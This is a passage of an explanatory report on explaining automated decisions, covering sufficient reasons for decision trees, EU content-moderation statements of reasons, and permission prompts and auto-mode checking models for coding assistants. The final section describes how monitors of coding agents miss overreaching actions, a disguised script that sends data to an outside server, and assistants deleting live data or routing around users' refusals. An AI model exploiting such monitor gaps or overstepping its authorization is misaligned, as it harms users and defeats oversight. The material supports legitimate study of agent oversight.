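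Finding a reason that is nearly the smallest is still hard for trees in general. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish trees with a very small and very reliable reason from trees where every moderately reliable reason includes almost all the facts. For Boolean circuits, which can represent more complicated rules compactly, finding the smallest reason is complete for the class NP^PP if δ is at least ½ and below 1. Checking a proposed answer to a problem in this class can mean counting outcomes over a vast number of cases. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), which connected this class to explaining neural networks, also rules out any reasonable polynomial-time approximation unless P = NP.

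### What has become tractable

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats all these tasks as the single problem of finding a small set S of facts whose value v(S) is at least δ. For a single decision, v(S) is the probability that the decision stays the same (or, for contrastive reasons, that it changes). For a global explanation, v(S) is the average of that probability over all applicants. The paper proves that adding a fact never lowers the global average, although it can lower the probability for one decision. The deletion procedure therefore always finds a minimal global reason.

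With even odds, the loan rule has a global value of about 0.53 when nothing is known about the applicant, 0.8125 when we know whether they have a guarantor, and 0.875 when we also know either their income or their default record. At a threshold of 0.8, knowing whether the applicant has a guarantor is therefore enough, whereas the strict global reason needed three facts.

A program can find a minimal global δ-sufficient reason for a decision tree in polynomial time whenever it can compute the average in polynomial time, for example when the facts are independent. If the probabilities come from a fixed sample of cases, it can find both sufficient and contrastive global reasons in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. If the facts are also independent, a greedy method finds a global reason whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest.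 For a single decision by a neural network or a large collection of trees, finding even a minimal probabilistic reason from a fixed sample is still NP-hard.

The tractable problem therefore differs from the one a user faces when questioning a particular decision. A global reason can be right on average and still mislead people about a particular case. For example, an applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor gets the loan, but someone who knew only that she had no guarantor would expect a refusal.

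### What hardness means in practice

NP-hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every input, but methods can still be fast on typical inputs. Arenas and colleagues tested this with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a logical formula and is often quick on problems that are hard in theory. They trained decision trees to recognise a handwritten "1" from 784 black or white pixels. Even for trees with 500 leaves, finding the smallest sufficient reason on a 2020 laptop took an average of 2.6 seconds for images the tree classed as a "1" and half a second for the others.

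At 2.6 seconds each, 400 decisions would take about 17 minutes of computing, which an assistant could do overnight. But the smallest reasons for a "1" in the largest tree averaged 44 pixels. A user with 20 minutes would not read 400 lists of 44 facts, so reading time is a much tighter limit than computing time.

Probabilistic reasons were slower to find than exact ones and often not much shorter. On images of 25 pixels and a tree with 50 leaves, the smallest exact reason had 8.3 pixels on average and took 0.04 seconds to find. Allowing a 5 per cent chance of a different result shortened it to 7.7 pixels but took 33 seconds. These figures are averages over only three images. Requiring only a 60 per cent chance of the same result cut the reason to 2.7 pixels but left a lot of room for error.

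In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to an assistant's work. Their policy uses ten facts to decide whether to allow or block an agent's actions, such as sending a file to an outside address. The facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out every minimal reason exactly. Explaining why an action was blocked took two or three facts, because a single blocking rule is enough to block it. Explaining why an action was allowed took three to six, because the facts had to rule out all eight blocking rules. These longer explanations are inconvenient for someone supervising an assistant, who may need to undo the actions that go ahead.

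The researchers also asked language models, with extended reasoning switched off, to find a minimal reason by querying the policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 58 per cent of 120 cases, and in 75 per cent when instructed to remove any fact the decision didn't depend on. Even with that instruction, 17 per cent of its answers weren't sufficient. The deletion procedure gets every case right with ten checks. A small model trained on 2,000 examples of the procedure reached 92 per cent on the policy it was trained on but 48 per cent on three new ones, mostly because it cited too many facts. There is little reason to use a model for this task where software can run the exact procedure.

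That option requires an explicit rule with a manageable list of facts. An assistant that uses a large neural network to judge which email matters has neither, and the hardness results for networks are a greater concern there.

### Correct reasons that do not help

Some evidence suggests that sufficient reasons help people predict what a system will do. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) reports a user study in which participants saw explanations of an image classifier's output. The precision of their predictions was 8.1 per cent higher with sufficient conditions than with scores for how much each concept had contributed. In a separate task, counterfactuals had a 14.2 per cent advantage over the scores.

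Removing irrelevant facts may help understanding less than the formal definition suggests. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught participants to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from explained examples, then tested them on new ones without explanations. Leaving out irrelevant details made participants faster. Grouping details that led to the same result, such as "water or mud" for a flower's habitat, made them more accurate, but a minimal sufficient reason only leaves facts out and doesn't group the rest.

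Someone who wants to change a decision may need something other than a sufficient reason for it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a sufficient reason may include facts that nobody can change, such as age. A reason that includes only changeable facts can also mislead. "Low income and no guarantor" is a correct and minimal reason for refusing both the applicant with a clean record and the one with a past default. If both find better-paid work and apply again, only the one with the clean record gets the loan.

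A contrastive reason would have prevented this by telling the applicant with the default to find a guarantor, or to change both her income and her record. A different kind of global statement would also have worked. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, look for conditions that hold in every case with a given outcome. Everyone the lender refuses lacks a guarantor, so any refused applicant could prevent a refusal by finding one. Such conditions are easy to compute for decision trees and points scores, and the researchers suggest SAT solvers for neural networks. However, the conditions don't always exist in a useful form, and the approved applicants in the loan example have no fact in common.

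These reasons can contain only facts that the rule uses. When the newsletter rule mentioned earlier archives a school bulletin, "newsletter" and "unopened for a month" are a sufficient reason, and changing either would have kept the bulletin in the inbox. The user would object because the bulletin came from the school, but the rule doesn't use the sender, so no sufficient or contrastive reason will include it.

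## Billions of stated reasons for content moderation

Social networks, app stores and online marketplaces moderate content by removing or hiding material that breaks the law or their own rules. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to send a "statement of reasons" explaining each decision to the user whose material they restrict. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, describes this statement as the most developed kind of record whose content is prescribed for each individual decision. Platforms produce about 21 million statements a day, far too many to write by hand.

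### What a statement must contain

Article 17 of the DSA applies to hosting services, companies that store material for their users. A company must give a user a statement of reasons when it removes, blocks or demotes something they posted, stops paying them, or suspends or closes their account, on the grounds that the material is illegal or breaks its terms. The duty doesn't apply if the company has no contact details for the user, if the material is deceptive bulk advertising, or if an authority ordered the restriction.

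According to the text of the law that the Council of the EU published, a statement must give at least:

- the restriction and, where relevant, the territory it covers and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances the company relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative
- any use of automated tools to find the material or to decide what to do with it
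- the law or contract term in question, and why the material breaks it
- the ways in which the user can challenge the decision.

The information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and must reasonably allow the user to challenge the decision effectively. Like the Court of Justice's test for credit scores, this standard depends on what the reader can do with the explanation. However, a company with millions of decisions to explain could argue that it can't reasonably be very precise.

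Users of online platforms have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform cannot leave the answer to software alone. They can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, which costs them little or nothing and normally decides within 90 days. Its decisions do not bind the platform, but users can still go to court. (Small platforms are mostly exempt from these duties, though not from Article 17.)

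Online platforms must also send a copy of each statement, with personal data removed, to the European Commission's public database. According to the Commission's *API and Schema*, a platform's software can submit up to 100 statements at a time. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that the database holds neither the moderated material nor the options for redress. Researchers who study the database therefore see less than the user, who may also have received a fuller message than the public copy.

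### Who has to read them

On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day and 245 a second. Platforms marked 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated, roughly 9 million a day. If a moderator needed two minutes to write each statement, a day's statements would take about 88,000 people working eight hours each, so even when a human makes the decision, the reason usually has to come from a template.

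Each user has far fewer statements to read. If platforms spread the statements evenly over the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants, each person would get about eight in six months, or one every three weeks. The real distribution is uneven, and many statements go to businesses. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, found that Google Shopping alone accounted for more than half of the statements in a sample from November 2023. By contrast, an assistant that makes 400 decisions a day presents all of them to one person. Most users of a social network have time to read the explanations they get, so the problem is whether those explanations are worth reading.

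### What the user learns

The database copy is a form with fixed choices for most fields and free text for the rest. Kaushal and colleagues counted 33 fields in January 2024, only eight of which platforms always had to complete. The table shows a made-up statement that combines Facebook's stock wording from late 2023 with plausible entries for the other fields.

| Field | What the form allows | Entry |
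|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Fixed list | Removal of content |
| Ground | Illegal, or against the terms | Against the terms |
| Category | 16 options | Other violation of the provider's terms |
| Facts and circumstances | Up to 5,000 characters | "This content was determined to violate terms of use" |
| Contract term | Up to 500 characters | A violation of "sections 3.2" of the terms of service |
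| Link to the term | Optional | Empty |
| Automated detection | Yes or no | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not | Partially |

The category in the table was the most common one in the database in September 2026.

Suppose this statement concerns a holiday photo with a joke in the caption. The user learns that Facebook removed the photo because it thinks the post broke section 3.2, and that software was involved. They aren't told whether the problem was the photo, the joke or something in the background, or what would have kept the post up, so they have to guess what to change if they want to post it again.

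### Stock sentences

Kaushal and colleagues analysed more than 131 million statements that very large platforms submitted over ten days. The form gives platforms 5,000 characters to describe the facts behind a decision, and most filled this space with standard text. Google Shopping submitted the same paragraph in 99.5 per cent of its statements, listing the kinds of information it generally considers, such as product data and website quality. TikTok used one sentence in 98.5 per cent of its statements, saying that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them, one for content and one for accounts. Across all platforms, 99.9 per cent of statements lacked a link to the relevant law or term.

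Stock wording can still be useful. Google Shopping also had to name the term that a listing had broken, and its most common entry, at 37 per cent, was "promotional overlay on image". A seller who reads this knows to upload the picture again without the "half price" banner. The entry works much like a counterfactual explanation, and a seller learns more from its four words than from the long paragraph next to them. TikTok's most common ground, harassment and bullying, at least narrows down the problem, but its second most common, "Community Guidelines", does not.

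A platform can explain millions of decisions with a short list of reasons, provided each reason identifies something the user can change. This is easier for product listings, which tend to go wrong in a few standard ways, than for jokes or political arguments. AliExpress went further and told sellers what was wrong with the particular listing, for example that they had selected the wrong brand name. It wrote most of its explanations in Chinese, so those help only sellers who read Chinese.

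The sample dates from two months after the database opened, and platforms have had time to improve since. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarizes a later, more complete study of social media, which found that platforms formally complied but left out many informative optional details. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined all 630 million statements that the eight largest social networks submitted in the second half of 2025. TikTok's were the most complete. Pinterest gave the type of content as "other" in every statement and almost always specified it as a "Pin", its name for any post, whether picture or video.

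### Two sets of figures that should match

Very large platforms also publish summary reports on their moderation twice a year. These have followed a common template since July 2025, so their totals should in principle agree with the database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against material that broke their terms. The table gives their figures for the second half of 2025, in millions.

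| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report | Database total as a share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 107% |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 95% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 91% |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 65% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 4% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 3% |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 | 0.6% |
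| X | None | 20.87 | 0% |

Where the database has a gap, the platform may still have given users an explanation but failed to send the database a copy, or filed the copy under another heading. Snapchat's database entries include 1.76 million actions in response to users' reports of illegal content, whereas its own summary counts fewer than 3,000, so it probably sorted some actions differently. But that difference would account for less than a tenth of the 19 million missing from its row in the table.

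The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but did not mark a single statement as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it made practically all of the decisions on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. The official figure of 43 per cent therefore depends on how companies fill in the form, and the real share may be higher. The entry on automation is one of the more useful parts of a statement for users, because a decision no human has looked at may be a better candidate for an appeal.

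Statements also reach the database more slowly than the Commission's description of it as "almost real-time" suggests. Half of TikTok's statements took more than about 17 days to arrive, and half of X's took more than 30. These delays affect researchers and regulators, but not necessarily users. The Commission discussed inconsistencies and data quality with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

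Some details are missing even from a correctly completed form. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million statements from the database's first four months and found that platforms applied 99 per cent of decisions uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. They also note that platforms do not have to report the language of the content, so it would be hard to tell from the database if a filter kept mistaking Maltese jokes for threats.

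Statements also may not show whether a post was illegal. In the 2023 sample, platforms based 99.8 per cent of decisions on their own terms. But LinkedIn and Pinterest, for example, say that they file content under their terms when it breaks both those terms and the law. The form has an optional box for such cases. Snapchat was the only one of the eight social networks to use it systematically, and ticked it for 28.9 per cent of its decisions based on its terms. A user who learns only that a post broke the terms can't tell whether publishing it elsewhere would be legal.

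### Whether thin reasons are enough to prompt an appeal

Vague explanations have not stopped people from appealing. Users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies also reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

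The Commission does not give the total number of decisions over the two years. At the September 2026 rate, it would be about 15 billion, and users would have appealed roughly one in a hundred. This estimate is rough because the volume changes and many actions never reach the database.

These appeals do not show that the reasons were sufficient. A statement tells the user both that the platform acted and why, and learning that it acted can be enough to prompt an appeal, since users know what they posted and may feel sure it was harmless. This notice is especially valuable when a platform quietly limits a post's reach, because someone whose video gets few views might otherwise blame the video. In the 2023 sample, about half of the restrictions that platforms listed as "other" made videos ineligible for recommendation in the "For You" feed.

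A good reason should also help people decide which decisions to appeal and what to argue. Kaushal and colleagues doubt that users can build a well-argued case from generic statements. The 70 per cent failure rate for appeals is consistent with this, but it could equally mean that users hoped to win with weak cases, or that platforms rejected good appeals.

An appeal can also succeed without any argument, because qualified staff must supervise the answer to a complaint and appealing may get a human to look at the post for the first time. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to give Facebook and Instagram users a text box to explain their appeal and let them attach up to three files. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has four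 months from the end of November 2026 to do this. If users previously had nowhere to put an argument, a more specific reason from Meta would have been of limited use.

A platform could test the value of its reasons directly by sending specific reasons to some users and stock sentences to others, then checking whether the first group appealed more of the wrong decisions and fewer of the correct ones. The Commission's totals can't be used to measure this because they combine every kind of statement.

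### Why 30 per cent is not the error rate

Appealed decisions are probably wrong more often than others, because people choose which decisions to appeal and presumably prefer the ones that look wrong. The 30 per cent reversal rate therefore can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions, users appeal 10,000 and the platform reverses 3,000. Assume for now that the platform always decides appeals correctly. Then 3,000 of the appealed decisions were wrong and 7,000 were correct, but we can't tell how many of the other 990,000 were wrong. All of the error rates in the table are consistent with these results.

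| Error rate of all decisions | Wrong decisions | Share of wrong decisions that users appeal | Share of correct decisions that users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 100% | 0.70% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 15% | 0.71% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 3% | 0.78% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 1% | 1% |

The error rate is 30 per cent only if users are equally likely to appeal wrong and correct decisions. In that case, their appeals would be no better than a random draw, and the stated reasons would not be helping them choose which decisions to appeal. If users are good at spotting mistakes, the error rate is lower. It can also be higher, if people with a good case are more likely to give up than people with a bad one.

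The assumption that platforms answer appeals correctly is also doubtful. A platform may reverse a correct decision to avoid an argument, or uphold a wrong one. The 52 per cent figure suggests that platforms uphold some wrong decisions, but it comes from a tiny group of unusually persistent users and can't be applied to everyone whose appeal failed.

Platforms' own figures for their automated systems look much better. Precision is the share of flagged items that actually break the rules. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues compiled, it ranged from 86 per cent for user content on YouTube to 99.8 per cent on X. TikTok reported 97.6 per cent. If 2.4 per cent of all TikTok's decisions were wrong and 30 per cent of appeals rightly succeeded, its users would have to be about 17 times as likely to appeal a wrong decision as a correct one. That is believable, so high precision is compatible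 with a high reversal rate. However, the companies that report these figures also decide what counts as breaking their rules.

None of this covers material that a platform wrongly left online. By Facebook's own figures, its automated systems caught only 52 per cent of the content they should have caught. A platform must tell anyone who reports a post as illegal what it decided, but if nobody reports the post and the platform decides to do nothing, it issues no statement.

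The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms must publish error rates for their automated moderation. An outsider could check these rates by reviewing a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed. A thousand decisions would be enough to measure an error rate of around 3 per cent to within about one percentage point. The public database isn't enough for this check, because it contains billions of reasons for restricting posts but not the posts themselves. Researchers have to apply separately for access to the posts.

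## Asking permission for every action of a coding assistant

A coding assistant asks permission before it edits files or runs commands on the programmer's computer, because a single bad command can wipe out a week of work. Each prompt shows one action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it, and a day's work can bring hundreds of prompts. Social networks, by contrast, explain a decision after they have made it, and a typical user gets one such explanation every few weeks.

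Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, reports that by default it could read files freely but needed explicit approval to edit them or run a command. Anthropic began to replace that default in August 2026, and published figures on how users had been answering the approval prompts.

### What a prompt shows

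Suppose a user asks the assistant to rebuild a website, and the assistant requests permission to run `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes the folder "dist" and everything in it. This is usually harmless because the folder usually holds only the output of the last build, which the next build will recreate. The prompt shows the command, but the user has to work out the consequence. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which people answer such prompts against the clock. Players blocked this harmless command 45 per cent of the time.

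Other commands reveal even less. `npm run analyze` runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script ran a routine analysis and then sent the results to an outside server. The prompt didn't show the script, though a log just above it showed the whole thing. Players approved the command 64.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of the other 36 threats.

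Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 32 per cent said they check the file named in a request, and 25 per cent said they focus on the command or its title. Neither shows them whether they can undo the action. The researchers suggest that prompts should include this information and explain how to recover, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

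Users may also not know what refusing a request does. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an assistant open a password file may object only to that command, or to anything that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues want assistants to let users say which they mean.

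### How people answer

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had reported 93 per cent in March. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time.

The 97 per cent approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands. A user may also reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, which is seldom a reason to refuse a command that lists some files. The 39 per cent does show that Claude Code's users are willing to say no when a question seems worth their time. Checking a plan also takes less time, since a minute spent on a plan that leads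 to 60 commands works out at one second per command.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts weren't working. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent had a rule that covered every shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program, which can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

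Practitioners describe much the same thing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them, and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests.

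These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and the survey respondents may overrate themselves. About 73 per cent said they fully understood what their assistants do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. Still, about 77 per cent of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they should notice a dangerous command among routine ones.

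### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed.

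The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The company also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other entries in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
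| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human approval would have added very little to the check. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Testers caught about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that got past the check.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check performed equally well throughout. Approval fatigue would predict this decline, but tiredness that built up during the session can't explain most of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work.

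The decline could also have another explanation. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

### What the trial can support

Anthropic was assessing its own product, and both results depend on which commands the test included. In its article, Anthropic describes these commands only as clearly dangerous. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in the trial. This matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

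The testers were in an artificial environment and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have approved deletions because they didn't care about the files. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. However, the testers also knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger, but an error of a few percentage points in either direction would not close a gap of 75 points.

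A more serious limit for studying explanations is that the trial never varied them. Every tester saw the dangerous command in the same kind of prompt, so we can't tell from the result who didn't look and who looked but didn't understand. The failure of these prompts also doesn't show that better ones would fail too.

A simple experiment could test whether describing a command's effect makes people refuse harmful commands more often. Half of the testers would see only the command, and the other half would also see one line about its effect, such as "This deletes the only copy of the customer records." The second group would need to see such a line on every harmless prompt too, since otherwise the line's presence would be a warning. If Anthropic had split its 1,053 testers this way, it would have had roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 13.6 to 20 per cent.

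### When a third of the commands are dangerous

People did much better in Wauters's game, which recorded 409,000 decisions.

| | Anthropic's trial | Wauters's game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Paid testers | Volunteers playing online |
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of all commands |
| Participants knew to look for them | No | Yes |
| Other work to do | A coding task | None |
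| Dangerous commands caught | 13.6% | About two-thirds |

The comparison is loose, because the commands and the people differed. Some of the players' success also came from blocking too many commands. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Wauters adds that real threats are much rarer and that players knew they were being tested. Even so, the game is evidence that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they expect one and have nothing else to do.

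A programmer at work has less reason to read each prompt carefully than a player in the game. Suppose 100 prompts arrive each day, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and careful reading takes ten seconds. Finding each dangerous command would then take nearly three hours of reading, spread over ten working days. In the game, it took half a minute of reading to find a threat. Some apparent carelessness at work may therefore be a reasonable judgement about time, which better wording would not change unless it also made the prompts much faster to read.

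Inattention was only part of the players' problem. They missed 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes an entire disk, but 35 per cent of those that tried to access something outside the task, such as a file of passwords. They missed 52.5 per cent of the three threats hidden behind a familiar script name, against 28.4 per cent of comparable undisguised threats. Better explanations could help most with these disguised threats, because the command looks familiar and the danger is in what it does. The game did not test whether showing the script in the prompt instead of the log would have helped.

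### Letting software answer the prompts

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three levels of review. Actions that only read or search go ahead at once. So do edits to files within the project, which the user can review and reverse later. The second model checks everything else. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, then a slower pass reasons about the blocked actions and releases those that seem fine. When the model refuses an action, Claude Code gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

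The checking model reads what the user wrote and the commands Claude wants to run. It does not see Claude's explanations, because Anthropic worried that claims such as "the user implicitly approved this" could persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not see the results of earlier commands. When Anthropic included both, the check got worse at catching actions that went too far. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to judge and less influenced by Claude's framing. By contrast, 67 per cent of the practitioners in the survey said they look at the assistant's reasoning, logs or record of steps to work out what it did.

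In the March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work. At that rate, a user whose assistant took 400 harmless actions a day would get fewer than two false alarms a day. The check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

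Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

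This evidence comes from real work, unlike the trial's, but nobody assigned users to a mode. People who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 in auto mode, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones. Harm would then be more common in auto mode despite its lower percentage. There is no particular reason to expect such a difference in flagging, but Anthropic's article doesn't rule it out. Auto mode's lower percentage is more impressive because the mode lets Claude work longer without a pause, which gives each session more chances to go wrong.

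On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that later versions start in auto mode on every plan, at least in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode, so the change now reaches people who don't write software. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

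In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode's check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. By the trial's figures, an assistant in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as one under manual approval for the same number to get through. If the figures hold outside the trial, that leaves a wide margin for the extra dangerous commands that longer sessions and bigger tasks might bring.

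### Limits that only the user knows

They may not hold where the danger depends on what the user meant. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on everyday maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asks the assistant to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The user is allowed to delete only their own files but doesn't mention this, and the assistant proposes deleting a colleague's as well.

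Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted limits, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. Claude Code's check also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions, so there is no good evidence that it could distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. These results are consistent with Anthropic's 89 per cent, because the commands in that trial were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting a file here is dangerous only if the file belongs to the wrong person.

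Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the assistant had read. Across all the settings tested, nine models missed 58 per cent of these actions, and 59 per cent when they were also given each file's owner and other current details. The fact that a file belongs to Sam is useful only alongside a rule that Sam's files are off limits. When the request stated the limits, the miss rate fell to 9 per cent, and to 1 per cent with the extra details as well.

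The user often knows context that the request leaves out, and could act on a short prompt straight away. "Delete 14 files, 6 of them Sam's" would tell that user enough to decide, but it would not be enough for a checking model that had seen only the request. This is the best argument for still asking people about some actions. It does not support asking about all of them, because a user could easily miss the line about Sam in the sixtieth prompt of the day.

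### From approving to interrupting

Users had started to change how they supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users interrupt Claude in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, where a turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically rises from about 20 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

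Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. A beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because the assistant already stops each time. An experienced user lets it run and steps in when something looks wrong. The reasons users gave or implied for interrupting only partly fit this explanation. They interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, but also because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent), or because they already had what they needed (7 per cent). Users with hundreds of sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay, so some may have supervised it loosely from the beginning.

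In *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code the assistant wrote. They more often waited until a turn had finished and then asked for a correction, partly because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds.

Interrupting works well when an assistant is drifting in the wrong direction, because a programmer who sees it rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after two files instead of twenty. It is much less effective against a single irreversible command, which may finish before the user has read it. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. Of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69 per cent said they interrupt or redirect the assistant when necessary, but 40 per cent said they let it run with little active monitoring, and about half check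 the result afterwards. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything."

### Restoring the overseer's ability

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build agents makes people bad at overseeing them, and would resist the conclusion that software should take over. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." A user who approves hundreds of harmless commands gets into the habit of approving, and loses the familiarity with the code needed to recognise a harmful one.

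They also describe how this could get worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, a tired user's approvals will reward plans that are smooth and easy to skim. Salerno and colleagues give a related warning about assistants that learn a user's preferences from past answers, since someone who clicked "allow" 50 times may have been in a hurry.

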